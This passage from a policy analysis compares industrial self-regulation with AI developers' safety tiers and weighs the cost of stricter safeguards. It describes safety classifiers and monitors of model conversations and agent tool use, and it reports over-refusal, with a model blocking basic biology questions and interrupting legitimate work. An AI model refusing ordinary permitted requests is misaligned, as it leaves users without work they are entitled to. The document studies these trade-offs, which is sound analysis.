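They first found that large, well-known firms were more likely to be members, as one would expect of companies with the most reputation to lose. Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members. Companies with poor records had more to gain from looking like the rest, and the rules did not exclude them.

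King and Lenox also found that members of Responsible Care did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and may have done so more slowly. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. The decline sped up after Responsible Care began, but only among firms outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have directed public pressure toward those firms. If so, it raised the industry's overall standard, but not that of its own members.

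The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that membership brought no benefit. In a second model, which compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, add that few firms joined or left, which gave the second model little data to work from. They corrected for firms choosing whether to join, extended the data to 2001, and still found no reduction in pollution per worker at members' plants. In several versions of their analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been without membership.

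By then the industry was changing the program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie defended it, replying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security program. From 2005, members had to have a third party certify their compliance. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents, though a modest benefit would be hard to detect because accidents are rare.

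The nuclear industry did better with a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear operators formed an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. They attribute its greater success to its having few members, who hardly competed with one another, and to its ability to report a bad plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and the commission shut down one of the plants. King summed up such research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that effective programs rely on an outside threat, usually from government or campaigners, and on impartial checks of who complies.

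Of the five cases, Responsible Care is the closest to the frontier safety policies of 2025. Like the chemical companies, AI developers wrote their own commitments after a loss of public trust seemed possible, and judged their own compliance. Both standards are mainly about procedures. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk leaves about as much room for interpretation as Responsible Care's "ongoing reduction" of waste.

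Unlike Responsible Care's members, AI developers act one at a time, and they publish far more about each decision than chemical companies did in their annual self-assessments. This makes it harder for a weak company to hide among strong ones. SB 53 also now penalizes large developers that fail to follow their published frameworks, a legal risk that no member of Responsible Care faced. But shared labels can still conceal differences, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low refusal rate under OpenAI's High safeguards showed.

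### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It spent the next decade arguing that the research had not shown such a threat.

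In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed six months earlier but not yet in force, required only that production fall by half by 2000. DuPont made the decision within a week of a scientific panel's report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week.

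Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont had already worked out the commercial case for restricting CFCs two years earlier. CFCs had become a poor business. American consumers and regulators had turned against them in spray cans in the 1970s, while European governments let their producers continue. As a result, US manufacturers lost about 20 percent of the world market and were left with idle plants. DuPont had identified substitutes by the end of that decade but dropped the research, since no customer would pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them, but it needed a law to create the market.

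The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 made such a law likely. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favor of international limits, which it preferred to a faster phaseout imposed by the United States alone. Maxwell and Briscoe call this the critical moment in the controversy and describe DuPont's 1988 announcement as a faster version of the same plan. ICI, a British competitor, said at the time that the announcement was no great change because everyone could see that CFCs were finished.

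The science still mattered, because without the ozone hole DuPont would have faced neither public pressure nor the prospect of regulation. The phaseout also carried real risks. Company officials told the Los Angeles Times that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*), and competitors abroad were developing their own. DuPont also made less profit than it had expected, because electronics makers found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs or their substitutes, and Congress taxed windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, which also damage the ozone layer.

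The announcement made a stricter treaty easier to agree on, since the largest producer had just said that a complete phaseout was feasible. Governments adopted one in London in 1990, with a phaseout deadline of 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995 with DuPont's encouragement. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 treaty only a partial solution and argues that business played a key role in making it effective afterward. Progress was slower where producers had less to gain. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and contrasts CFCs with methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting chemical covered by the treaty, whose phaseout ran late.

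DuPont's mixed motives therefore did not spoil the result. Similarly, Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was good publicity and may also have been right. DuPont's self-interest was useful because the company wanted a binding rule for everyone, governments were negotiating one, and CFC production is easy to count. AI developers have no treaty to tighten and no agreed quantity for a treaty to limit. DuPont moved fourteen years after the first warning, when it had a replacement to sell, which is a reason to doubt that leading companies will act early on their own.

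### Banks and Basel III

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on stricter rules known as Basel III. The most important concerned capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. Banks had to hold common equity equal to 4.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts a risky loan for more than a safe one, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent, for a total of 7 percent. The committee phased the requirement in and gave banks until January 2019 to meet it in full.

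Most large international banks met the final Basel III capital requirement years early, and almost all had met it by about 2015. Pressure from investors was one reason. Soon after the Basel Committee published the rules, analysts began asking banks for their "fully loaded" capital ratio, meaning the ratio they would have if the final rules already applied. A bank that planned to reach 7 percent in 2018 looked weak beside one that had already reached it, and the financial crisis had shown how quickly lenders abandon a bank that looks weak. Public knowledge of the final requirement therefore influenced banks more than the official deadline did.

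Banks faced pressure from supervisors as well as markets to adopt the stricter standards early. In 2011, European authorities told large banks to reach a capital ratio of 9 percent, defined somewhat differently than in Basel III, by mid-2012. In the United States, the Federal Reserve began to consider a bank's progress toward Basel III when deciding whether the bank could pay larger dividends.

A bank can raise its capital ratio without adding capital. Suppose a bank has $55 billion of equity and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 5.5 percent. It can reach 7 percent by raising another $15 billion of equity or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to about $786 billion. It can make that cut by lending less or by persuading its supervisor that its loans are safer than they seemed. Large banks calculated many of the risk weights with their own models, and in 2017 the Basel Committee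 agreed to limit how far those models could lower total risk-weighted assets.

AI developers are in a similar position when they choose the tests for whether a model has reached a threshold, except that no supervisor has to approve their method. They also lack the common number that made market pressure on banks effective. In 2012, an investor could rank two banks by their fully loaded capital ratios. Nobody can rank Anthropic's ASL-3 against OpenAI's High this way because the two companies define their tiers differently and publish different tests, so customers who wanted to reward the safer company would have trouble identifying it.

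Basel III also lets a bank's capital fall into the buffer in a crisis, provided the bank limits dividends and bonuses. When the pandemic began in 2020, supervisors encouraged banks to do this so that they could keep lending, but many were reluctant because they feared how investors would react. The same pressure had led banks to meet the standard early. An AI developer that wanted to remove safeguards it no longer thought necessary might face the same difficulty, however good its evidence.

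### Laboratory biosafety

Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for work with dangerous organisms. The four biosafety levels range from ordinary precautions at level 1 to sealed laboratories and full-body suits at level 4. In the United States, two government health agencies publish a manual that recommends levels for known organisms and for different kinds of work with them.

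The manual also covers organisms that nobody yet understands well. If a newly found virus is closely related to one that requires level 4, laboratories have to handle it at level 4 until they have enough data to confirm that level or assign another. This rule is nearly the same as Anthropic's "act as though" clause, and under both, following the rule counts as compliance.

Officials can also match the biosafety level to the task. In early 2020, US guidance called for level 3 to grow the virus that causes COVID-19 but allowed routine testing of patients' samples at level 2, with extra precautions. Requiring level 3 for all work with the virus would have left few hospitals able to test patients.

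Genetic engineering is the best example of stepping down from strict early safeguards. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody knew whether the resulting bacteria might spread disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that required high containment for many of these experiments and prohibited others. Scientists then tested the danger. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria, and the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most such work needed no special containment.

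This was possible partly because an advisory committee considered each proposed change in public, and the scientists who wanted looser rules did not have the final say. The NIH could also enforce its decisions because it paid for much of the research. Most importantly, the bacteria did not change while scientists studied them, so evidence from 1977 was still valid in 1980.

Moving to a lower level of containment is dangerous when the evidence supporting the move is wrong. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS after colleagues removed virus from a high-containment laboratory, believing they had inactivated it, and worked with it under weaker precautions. The infection spread outside the institute, and one person died.

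AI developers have copied the first half of this system. They apply stricter safeguards when they are uncertain, but have no comparable process for relaxing them. Neither Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4, nor OpenAI, for GPT-6 Astra in biology, has specified what result would let it remove those safeguards.

Better procedures would help only up to a point, because AI models, unlike bacteria, change quickly. A developer that showed one model to be harmless could rarely rely on that result for its successor. Biosafety precautions are often temporary because researchers learn enough about the organism to relax them, but precautions for AI models have so far continued from one model to the next.

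### What separated leaders from laggards

| Case | Who set the standard | What outsiders could measure | Who checked | Deadline | Way to step down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | The EPA | Pounds released | Nobody checked pledges, but reporting was compulsory | 1992 and 1995 | None |
| Responsible Care, before 2002 | The trade association | Pounds released, though the code set no target | Each company, for itself | None | None |
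| DuPont and CFCs | Governments, by treaty and national law | Tons produced | Governments | 2000, then the end of 1995 in the US | None; the exit was permanent |
| Basel III | Central banks and supervisors | Capital ratio | Bank supervisors | 2019 | Banks may use the buffer in a crisis |
| Biosafety | Government agencies | Infections and escapes, which are rare | Local committees, and the government for the most dangerous organisms | Before work begins | A lower level once the evidence supports it |
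| AI safeguards | Mostly the developers | Test results, but seldom actual harm | Some outside testers, mostly with the developer's permission | Usually a model's release | Developers may remove safeguards, but have published no test for doing so |

Early adoption raised standards most when a binding rule was coming and the early movers helped bring it about or showed that it was practical. DuPont's announcement did both. The banks showed that 7 percent was achievable well before 2019, and the rule then applied to any that had held back. In both cases the early movers also expected to gain from moving first, so early adoption did not depend on their goodwill.

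Measurement also mattered, but it was not enough by itself. The 33/50 program had better data than any of the other cases, yet its effect is still disputed because companies that ignored it lost only some publicity. Good data made it possible to challenge false claims of success. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was not working only because a separate law had forced every large chemical plant, member or not, to publish its emissions.

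Poor performers could hide in Responsible Care because any company could join, the code specified procedures instead of results, each member graded itself, and nobody lost membership for doing badly. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses how such companies are drawn to a program that makes them look better and, once inside, can leave the work to others. Removing any one of the four features would make hiding harder, and the nuclear operators' program left out most of them.

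Five prominent cases cannot prove a general rule, and the successes had advantages that AI developers may never have, such as a single quantity to count. But the comparison suggests that AI developers are most exposed in how their precautions are checked. The precautions resemble those in biosafety, while the arrangements for checking them are closer to those of Responsible Care. California's law now penalizes developers for breaking their promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise, so a company can comply fully while promising little.

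## What stricter safeguards cost, and who pays

Stricter safeguards take up a developer's computing power and staff time, and reduce its sales. They also block some users' harmless requests and delay whatever good the models would do for the public. Developers have published figures for the computing power and for some of the mistaken blocks, but estimates of lost revenue and delayed research are mostly guesswork.

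### Running the filters

The costs of classifiers are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind the filters Anthropic later put on Claude Opus 4, reported that its classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model they protected. The researchers had already reduced this overhead by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals.

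A year later, the cost was much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a very simple classifier checks every exchange as the model writes, and a larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, checks more closely. The paper puts the overhead at 3.5 percent of the previous generation's. If the previous generation still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, the new system would add about 0.8 percent. The new system refused one production query in 2,000.

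Amodei has given a higher estimate, saying that bioweapons classifiers account for around 5 percent of total inference costs, the cost of running models for users. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on inference would spend $50 million of it on these classifiers. The estimates come from different systems and probably different models, so they need not agree.

Monitoring can take even less compute when the model does it itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of each conversation right after it responds. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the rating takes only a short instruction and a few words of output. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority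 ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 flags, far more than people could read closely, so Claude also gives each conversation a priority score for human review.

Monitoring an agent as it works seems to cost more. When customers use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behavior, "with significant compute cost", but its safety overview gives no figure.

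The cost of security is harder to estimate. Anthropic's 5.2 percent figure is a share of employees, not of spending, and a company of its size would have needed many of those people anyway.

### What delay cost Anthropic

In October 2026, Amodei argued publicly that precaution had cost Anthropic a lot of business. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose complaints about the company included $500 billion in computing deals and the weaker promises in version 3 of its safety policy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. They included keeping strict biology safeguards and holding back the Mythos-class models, which Anthropic first had in February but did not make generally available until June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

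The claim about the lead is plausible. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was roughly four months ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. But safeguards did not cause the whole delay. Fable 5 came out 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, and nine weeks after the April announcement. Some of the 15 weeks would have gone to ordinary testing, so the safeguards probably account for between nine and 15 weeks.

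Any estimate of what the delay cost in dollars is mostly guesswork. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and Anthropic was withholding the model from the public for most of that quarter. If a general release in April would have raised the quarter's revenue by 1 percent, the delay cost about $116 million. The true increase could be far larger. It could also be smaller, because Anthropic planned to charge the Glasswing partners once their free use ran out and may not have had the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model.

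Safeguards may also have hurt sales after the release. Mowshowitz attributes slower third-quarter growth partly to problems with data retention on Fable 5, whose traffic Anthropic keeps for 30 days. But he also cites unpopular Opus models and strong competition from Astra, and nobody has separated these effects.

Amodei said that Anthropic's biology safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. Plenty of evidence shows that the filters blocked harmless questions, but the evidence that this lost Anthropic customers comes mainly from Amodei himself.

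Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the nine decisions had substantial costs, but thought that other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, had compelled Anthropic to make several of them. If he is right, Anthropic still bore the costs of those decisions but deserves less credit for choosing them. A week after Amodei's post, he also complained that Anthropic's investor prospectus played down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If so, Anthropic emphasized its sacrifices more to safety advocates than to the investors who would pay for them.

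### Biologists and other blocked users

Users bore most of the burden of Fable 5's biology filters. When journalists at The Verge tried the model at its launch in June, it would not explain cell membranes, mitochondria, how mRNA vaccines work, what causes hay fever or how asthma drugs work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026). It sometimes answered "what is cancer" and "what is DNA". Anthropic told the journalists that it had deliberately blocked most questions about biological research because a model this good at scientific work could also help someone with bad intentions.

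Most people whose questions were blocked still got an answer, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 could handle nearly all of those questions. A student asking about mitochondria lost little, but a researcher who was paying for Fable 5 because the older model could not do the work lost much more. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users reported sessions stopping mid-task.

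Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and at first the restriction was invisible to users. AI researchers complained that they could not tell whether a poor answer came from a failure of the model or from a safeguard. They might waste days finding out. After the complaints, Anthropic made these safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff."

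In August, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic loosened the biology filters. It had spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the classifiers block. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update reduced the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school-level biology now mostly pass the filters, while dual-use work such as virology and toxicology still goes to the weaker model.

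The speed of that fix suggests that much of the earlier blocking was avoidable. Anthropic says its own tests found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", which is a good reason for strong filters but not for refusing to explain hay fever. In the company's defense, the alternative in June was probably to release the model later, which would have made every user wait, including the many who never ask about biology. Launching earlier with a crude filter put most of the burden on biologists instead.

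### Security defenders and trusted access

A filter for cybersecurity cannot become precise in the same way, because defenders and attackers often need the same thing. OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate defensive work. They could also interrupt tasks with no obvious link to security, especially long-running agent tasks. A ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for a business using the model through the API, the task stops.

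OpenAI did not report how often these interruptions happen. Most of its monitor's flags on the hard test set for GPT-5.3-Codex were wrong, but that is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would be interrupted.

Trusted-access schemes are meant to spare defenders this burden, and they do so for their core task. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed nearly all requests for exploits that prove a flaw is real. Approved defenders still did not get most other advanced help in OpenAI's tests, though the company had deliberately excluded much of that work from the program.

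The schemes also favor organizations that are already well connected. To exempt a customer from some of the ASL-3 biology filters in 2025, Anthropic wanted an established relationship, proof that the organization was legitimate, basic security measures and a record of following its usage policy. A large drug company can show all of these, but a new biotech firm or an independent researcher may not be able to, even if their work is harmless. Project Glasswing had a similar bias. For its first eight weeks, about 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws. Everyone else had to wait, including smaller companies whose software may have been just as vulnerable.

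### Delayed research and diverted staff

Nobody has measured what the public loses when a filter stops useful research. The loss is likely to be greatest in the fields where developers have the most reason to block requests, because research on dangerous pathogens and toxins can also produce medicines. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

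Even after investigating a case, a developer may not know whether it has prevented harm or obstructed science. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). These cases are therefore equally weak evidence that the blocks prevented attacks and that they stopped good research.

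Stricter safeguards can also draw safety staff away from other dangers. An engineer who spends months on biology filters is not working on defenses against cyberattacks or on models that deceive their developers. The evidence for this effect is limited and mixed. OpenAI's stricter controls on Astra in August interrupted some of its safety research, and OpenAI then moved that research to the new systems first. But Anthropic's largest reported transfer, of about 150 people, took engineers from product work. Work on one danger can also help with another, since Anthropic later used classifiers to guard against cyberattacks as well as biological weapons.

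### When the stricter tier is worth its cost

A developer that cannot rule out a threshold has to decide whether the added protection is worth these costs. The usual way to compare them is by expected value. The stricter tier is worth applying when:

chance the model is over the threshold × harm expected without the safeguards × share of that harm they prevent > cost of the safeguards

The "harm expected" is the average harm from a model that really is over the threshold, and it already accounts for the likelihood that nobody will misuse it. An expected harm of $10 billion could mean a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The cost of stricter safeguards should include losses to users and the public as well as the developer's own.

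Suppose a model over the threshold would cause $10 billion in expected harm, and safeguards costing $100 million would prevent 80 percent of it. If the model is over the threshold, the safeguards save $8 billion on average. Dividing $100 million by $8 billion shows that they break even when there is a 1.25 percent chance that the model is over the threshold. If the chance is higher, the safeguards are worth having, even if the model is very probably under the threshold.

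This is why "we could not rule it out" can be a sufficient reason to act. In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 models, a model that passed the test had about a 21 percent chance of having the dangerous ability, many times the break-even chance. A model that failed had about a 0.9 percent chance, so the developer could reasonably leave the safeguards off. But if the expected harm were $20 billion, the break-even chance would drop to about 0.6 percent, and the failing model would also warrant the stricter tier.

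The answer also moves a long way when the other assumptions change. In every case below, the expected harm is $10 billion.

| Assumption | Share of harm prevented | Total cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | $100 million | 1.25% |
| Safeguards half as effective | 40% | $100 million | 2.5% |
| Safeguards easy to defeat | 10% | $100 million | 10% |
| Four-fifths of the prevented harm happens through an unprotected rival instead | 16% | $100 million | 6.25% |
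| Safeguards half as effective, and the same rival | 8% | $100 million | 12.5% |
| Blocked research worth another $1 billion | 80% | $1.1 billion | 13.75% |

Developers know little about what share of harm their safeguards prevent. In a 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic wrote that its real-time defenses "substantially increase the time and skill required" to get dangerous information, and that even successful jailbreaks can make the model much less capable. Both are good signs, but neither measures the share of harm prevented.

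The safeguards may also not be running everywhere. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so less protection was likely lost than if the same number of exchanges had been with the public. Still, a developer that assumed full coverage when estimating the safeguards' benefit would have been wrong for most of a year.

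### Unprotected rivals

A safeguard achieves less if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, no public model seemed to match its ability to exploit software flaws. Constantin reported that by October Anthropic was saying a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched it. If attackers can use GLM-5.3 freely, restricting a model of Mythos Preview's ability now prevents much less harm than it did in the spring. The restriction's main benefit was the time it gave defenders to fix their software, so the calculation should count the harm attackers could have done in those months.

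The argument from rivals can lead to bad decisions if every developer uses it. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and the figures above apply to both. Each reasons that four-fifths of the harm it prevents would still happen through the other's model, so its own safeguards are worthwhile only if the chance is above 6.25 percent. If both apply safeguards, they prevent 80 percent of the harm for a total of $200 million, and the break-even chance is only 2.5 percent. At a chance of 4 percent, neither would apply safeguards on its own, even though it would be worthwhile for both to do so together.

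### Whose costs the developer counts

A developer pays for its own safeguards, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus as warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic itself could not pay for unlimited damage either. If a developer expected to bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion in the example, its private break-even chance would be 12.5 percent. At a 5 percent chance, leaving the safeguards off would save the developer money but make the public much worse off.

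A developer can also make the opposite mistake, because it does not pay for all the research its filters obstruct. *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), a summary of an essay by an anonymous biologist, argues that because all technology can do both good and harm, Anthropic must show that the balance in biology is unusually bad. That standard is too strict, since a small chance of a large enough harm can justify a precaution without such proof. But the biologist has a strong point about costs. If filters delay $1 billion worth of research, the break-even chance in the example rises from 1.25 to 13.75 percent, and a developer that counted only its computing bill and lost sales would miss the increase.

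## What a stricter tier tells regulators and competitors

Regulators and competitors rarely see how a developer weighs safety against profit, but they can see some of what it gives up. A developer that accepts lost sales and slower releases to apply a stricter tier may therefore convince them that it takes a danger seriously. Using the stricter safeguards may also show governments that they are practical and push competitors to match them.

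### When a precaution is believable

Economists call an act of this kind a costly signal. It shows that a developer is careful only if a careless developer would find it too expensive to copy:

net cost to a careful developer < reward for being believed < net cost to a careless developer

The reward could be better recruits, more trusting customers or friendlier officials. Suppose it is worth $200 million to either developer, and the stricter tier costs either one $300 million. The careful developer also values preventing the harm it expects the tier to avert at $200 million, so applying the tier would leave it $100 million better off. The careless developer puts no value on preventing harm, so it would end up $100 million worse off. Outsiders who see a developer apply the tier can therefore conclude that it is careful.

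The signal fails if the safeguards become cheap. If the tier cost $150 million, the careless developer would gain $50 million by copying it. The signal also fails if the announcement advertises the model, since a developer that says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability implies that its model is very strong. If that publicity is worth $150 million to either developer, the careless one's net cost falls from $300 million to $150 million, and it would again gain $50 million by copying.

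Biology filters probably fail the condition by now, because a careless developer could afford them. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and its classifiers have since become cheaper to run. A careless developer could also adopt the label and build weak filters, a problem that *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "fakeability". Outside test results are better evidence of care than the name of a tier, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low refusal rate under the High label shows.

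Withholding Claude Mythos Preview cost Anthropic much more, but it was also the best advertising of these cases. The restriction is still some evidence that Anthropic was being careful, because a careless company could have advertised the same test results and also sold the model.

The think tank CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by how the sender bears the cost. Each kind has an equivalent in AI developers' behavior, and each has a weakness.

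| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | By losing face if it breaks a public promise | Anthropic's 2025 promise to apply ASL-3 when it could not rule out a threshold | Anthropic could rewrite the promise, and did |
| Sunk costs | At the start | The security controls for ASL-3 | They also protect the company's own property |
| Installment costs | Over time | Running classifiers on users' conversations | The running cost has fallen sharply |
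| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of the money | Research on classifiers | Anthropic reused the work for cybersecurity |

Admitting independent evaluators comes closer to meeting the condition, because a developer that follows its own rules loses little by it, while one that breaks them risks exposure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discusses one example, Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. This signal also brings little publicity for any particular model.

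### Three messages for regulators

A regulator may care more about whether a company's safeguards would work as a general rule than about the company's character. When a developer applies stricter safeguards as a precaution, this can suggest that the safeguards are feasible, that self-regulation works, or that a government can safely write equally strict rules. The evidence supports the first claim much better than the other two.

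Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all run stronger biology safeguards on commercial products, so doing this is feasible for large developers. But Anthropic warned that the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

The claim that self-regulation works needs evidence about the companies that did not volunteer. Three developers acting cautiously cannot show that a fourth will.

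Regulators would need even more evidence to write a rule at the level of ASL-3, because it would cover developers with less money and models with different strengths, and it could be hard to change. If a government had copied Claude Fable 5's biology filters in June 2026, it might have required companies to keep blocking questions about hay fever for months after Anthropic found a better filter.

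### Heading off a law or inviting one

Companies may over-comply to prevent a new law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as deterring a political campaign. Consumers have to spend time and money to organize, so an industry that gives them part of what they want can make a campaign not worth the trouble.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign to win it would cost $30 million. The public would gain $70 million by campaigning. If the industry voluntarily provides safeguards worth $75 million, the law would add only $25 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. It ends up $5 million better off than if it had campaigned and won. The industry avoids the remaining safeguards the law would have required, which may be the most expensive. Maxwell and colleagues found some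 support for the theory in data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases when membership in conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, increased.

A company can also over-comply because it wants a law. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes a government that would tighten a standard if it knew compliance was cheap. One company can comply more cheaply than its rival, so it adopts the cleaner technology early to persuade the government to require it. The new rule raises both companies' costs, but raises the rival's more.

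One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows how profitable this can be. Two companies earn the same profit when both use the dirty technology. Even if the clean technology is expensive, a rule requiring it increases the more efficient company's profit by about 27 percent and cuts its rival's by about 86 percent. If the more efficient company adopts the technology alone before the rule, it loses about 44 percent of its profit. That loss pays off if the period after the rule counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it.

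In this example the government would be wrong to regulate, because the rule does more harm than good when the technology is expensive. But the efficient company profits from the rule, so it has a reason to pretend that compliance is cheap. Denicolò calls the result "over-overcompliance". A government that understands this incentive would trust the signal less and, in the model, would regulate only some of the time.

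Four conditions have to hold for this strategy to work:

- The company gains from the rule even though its own costs rise.
- The rule benefits society only if compliance is cheap.
- The government would not have acted without the signal.
- The company cares enough about later profits.

Denicolò thinks the oil company Arco may have used the strategy in California. Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to base its new fuel standard on it, while the industry's trade association opposed the rules. The industry became more concentrated afterward, which suggests Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense. Denicolò's other example is DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for CFCs.

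The two theories predict different lobbying. A company trying to head off a law would want no law, while a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would welcome one. Anthropic has repeatedly asked for federal legislation, and Amodei's November essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. This fits Denicolò's theory better than pre-emption. But a company that was sincerely afraid of its technology would ask for much the same laws, so lobbying alone is not enough to identify the motive.

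Denicolò's model also shows that before requiring safeguards like ASL-3, regulators should ask what those safeguards would cost a developer that had not already spent months developing the classifiers, as Anthropic had. Anthropic's statement that ASL-3 was affordable describes only its own costs.

### What lawmakers wrote

New York lawmakers treated the leading companies' voluntary policies as proof that such policies were practical, but still concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory. In the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), they found that major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were disclosing enough.

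Like California's SB 53, the law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds and the safeguards it applies based on its assessments. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law does not specify what a developer must do when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

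Precautionary applications probably had little influence on the law's original passage. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, within weeks of Claude Opus 4's release and before ChatGPT agent's. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers copied the practice of publishing a framework, which dates from 2023.

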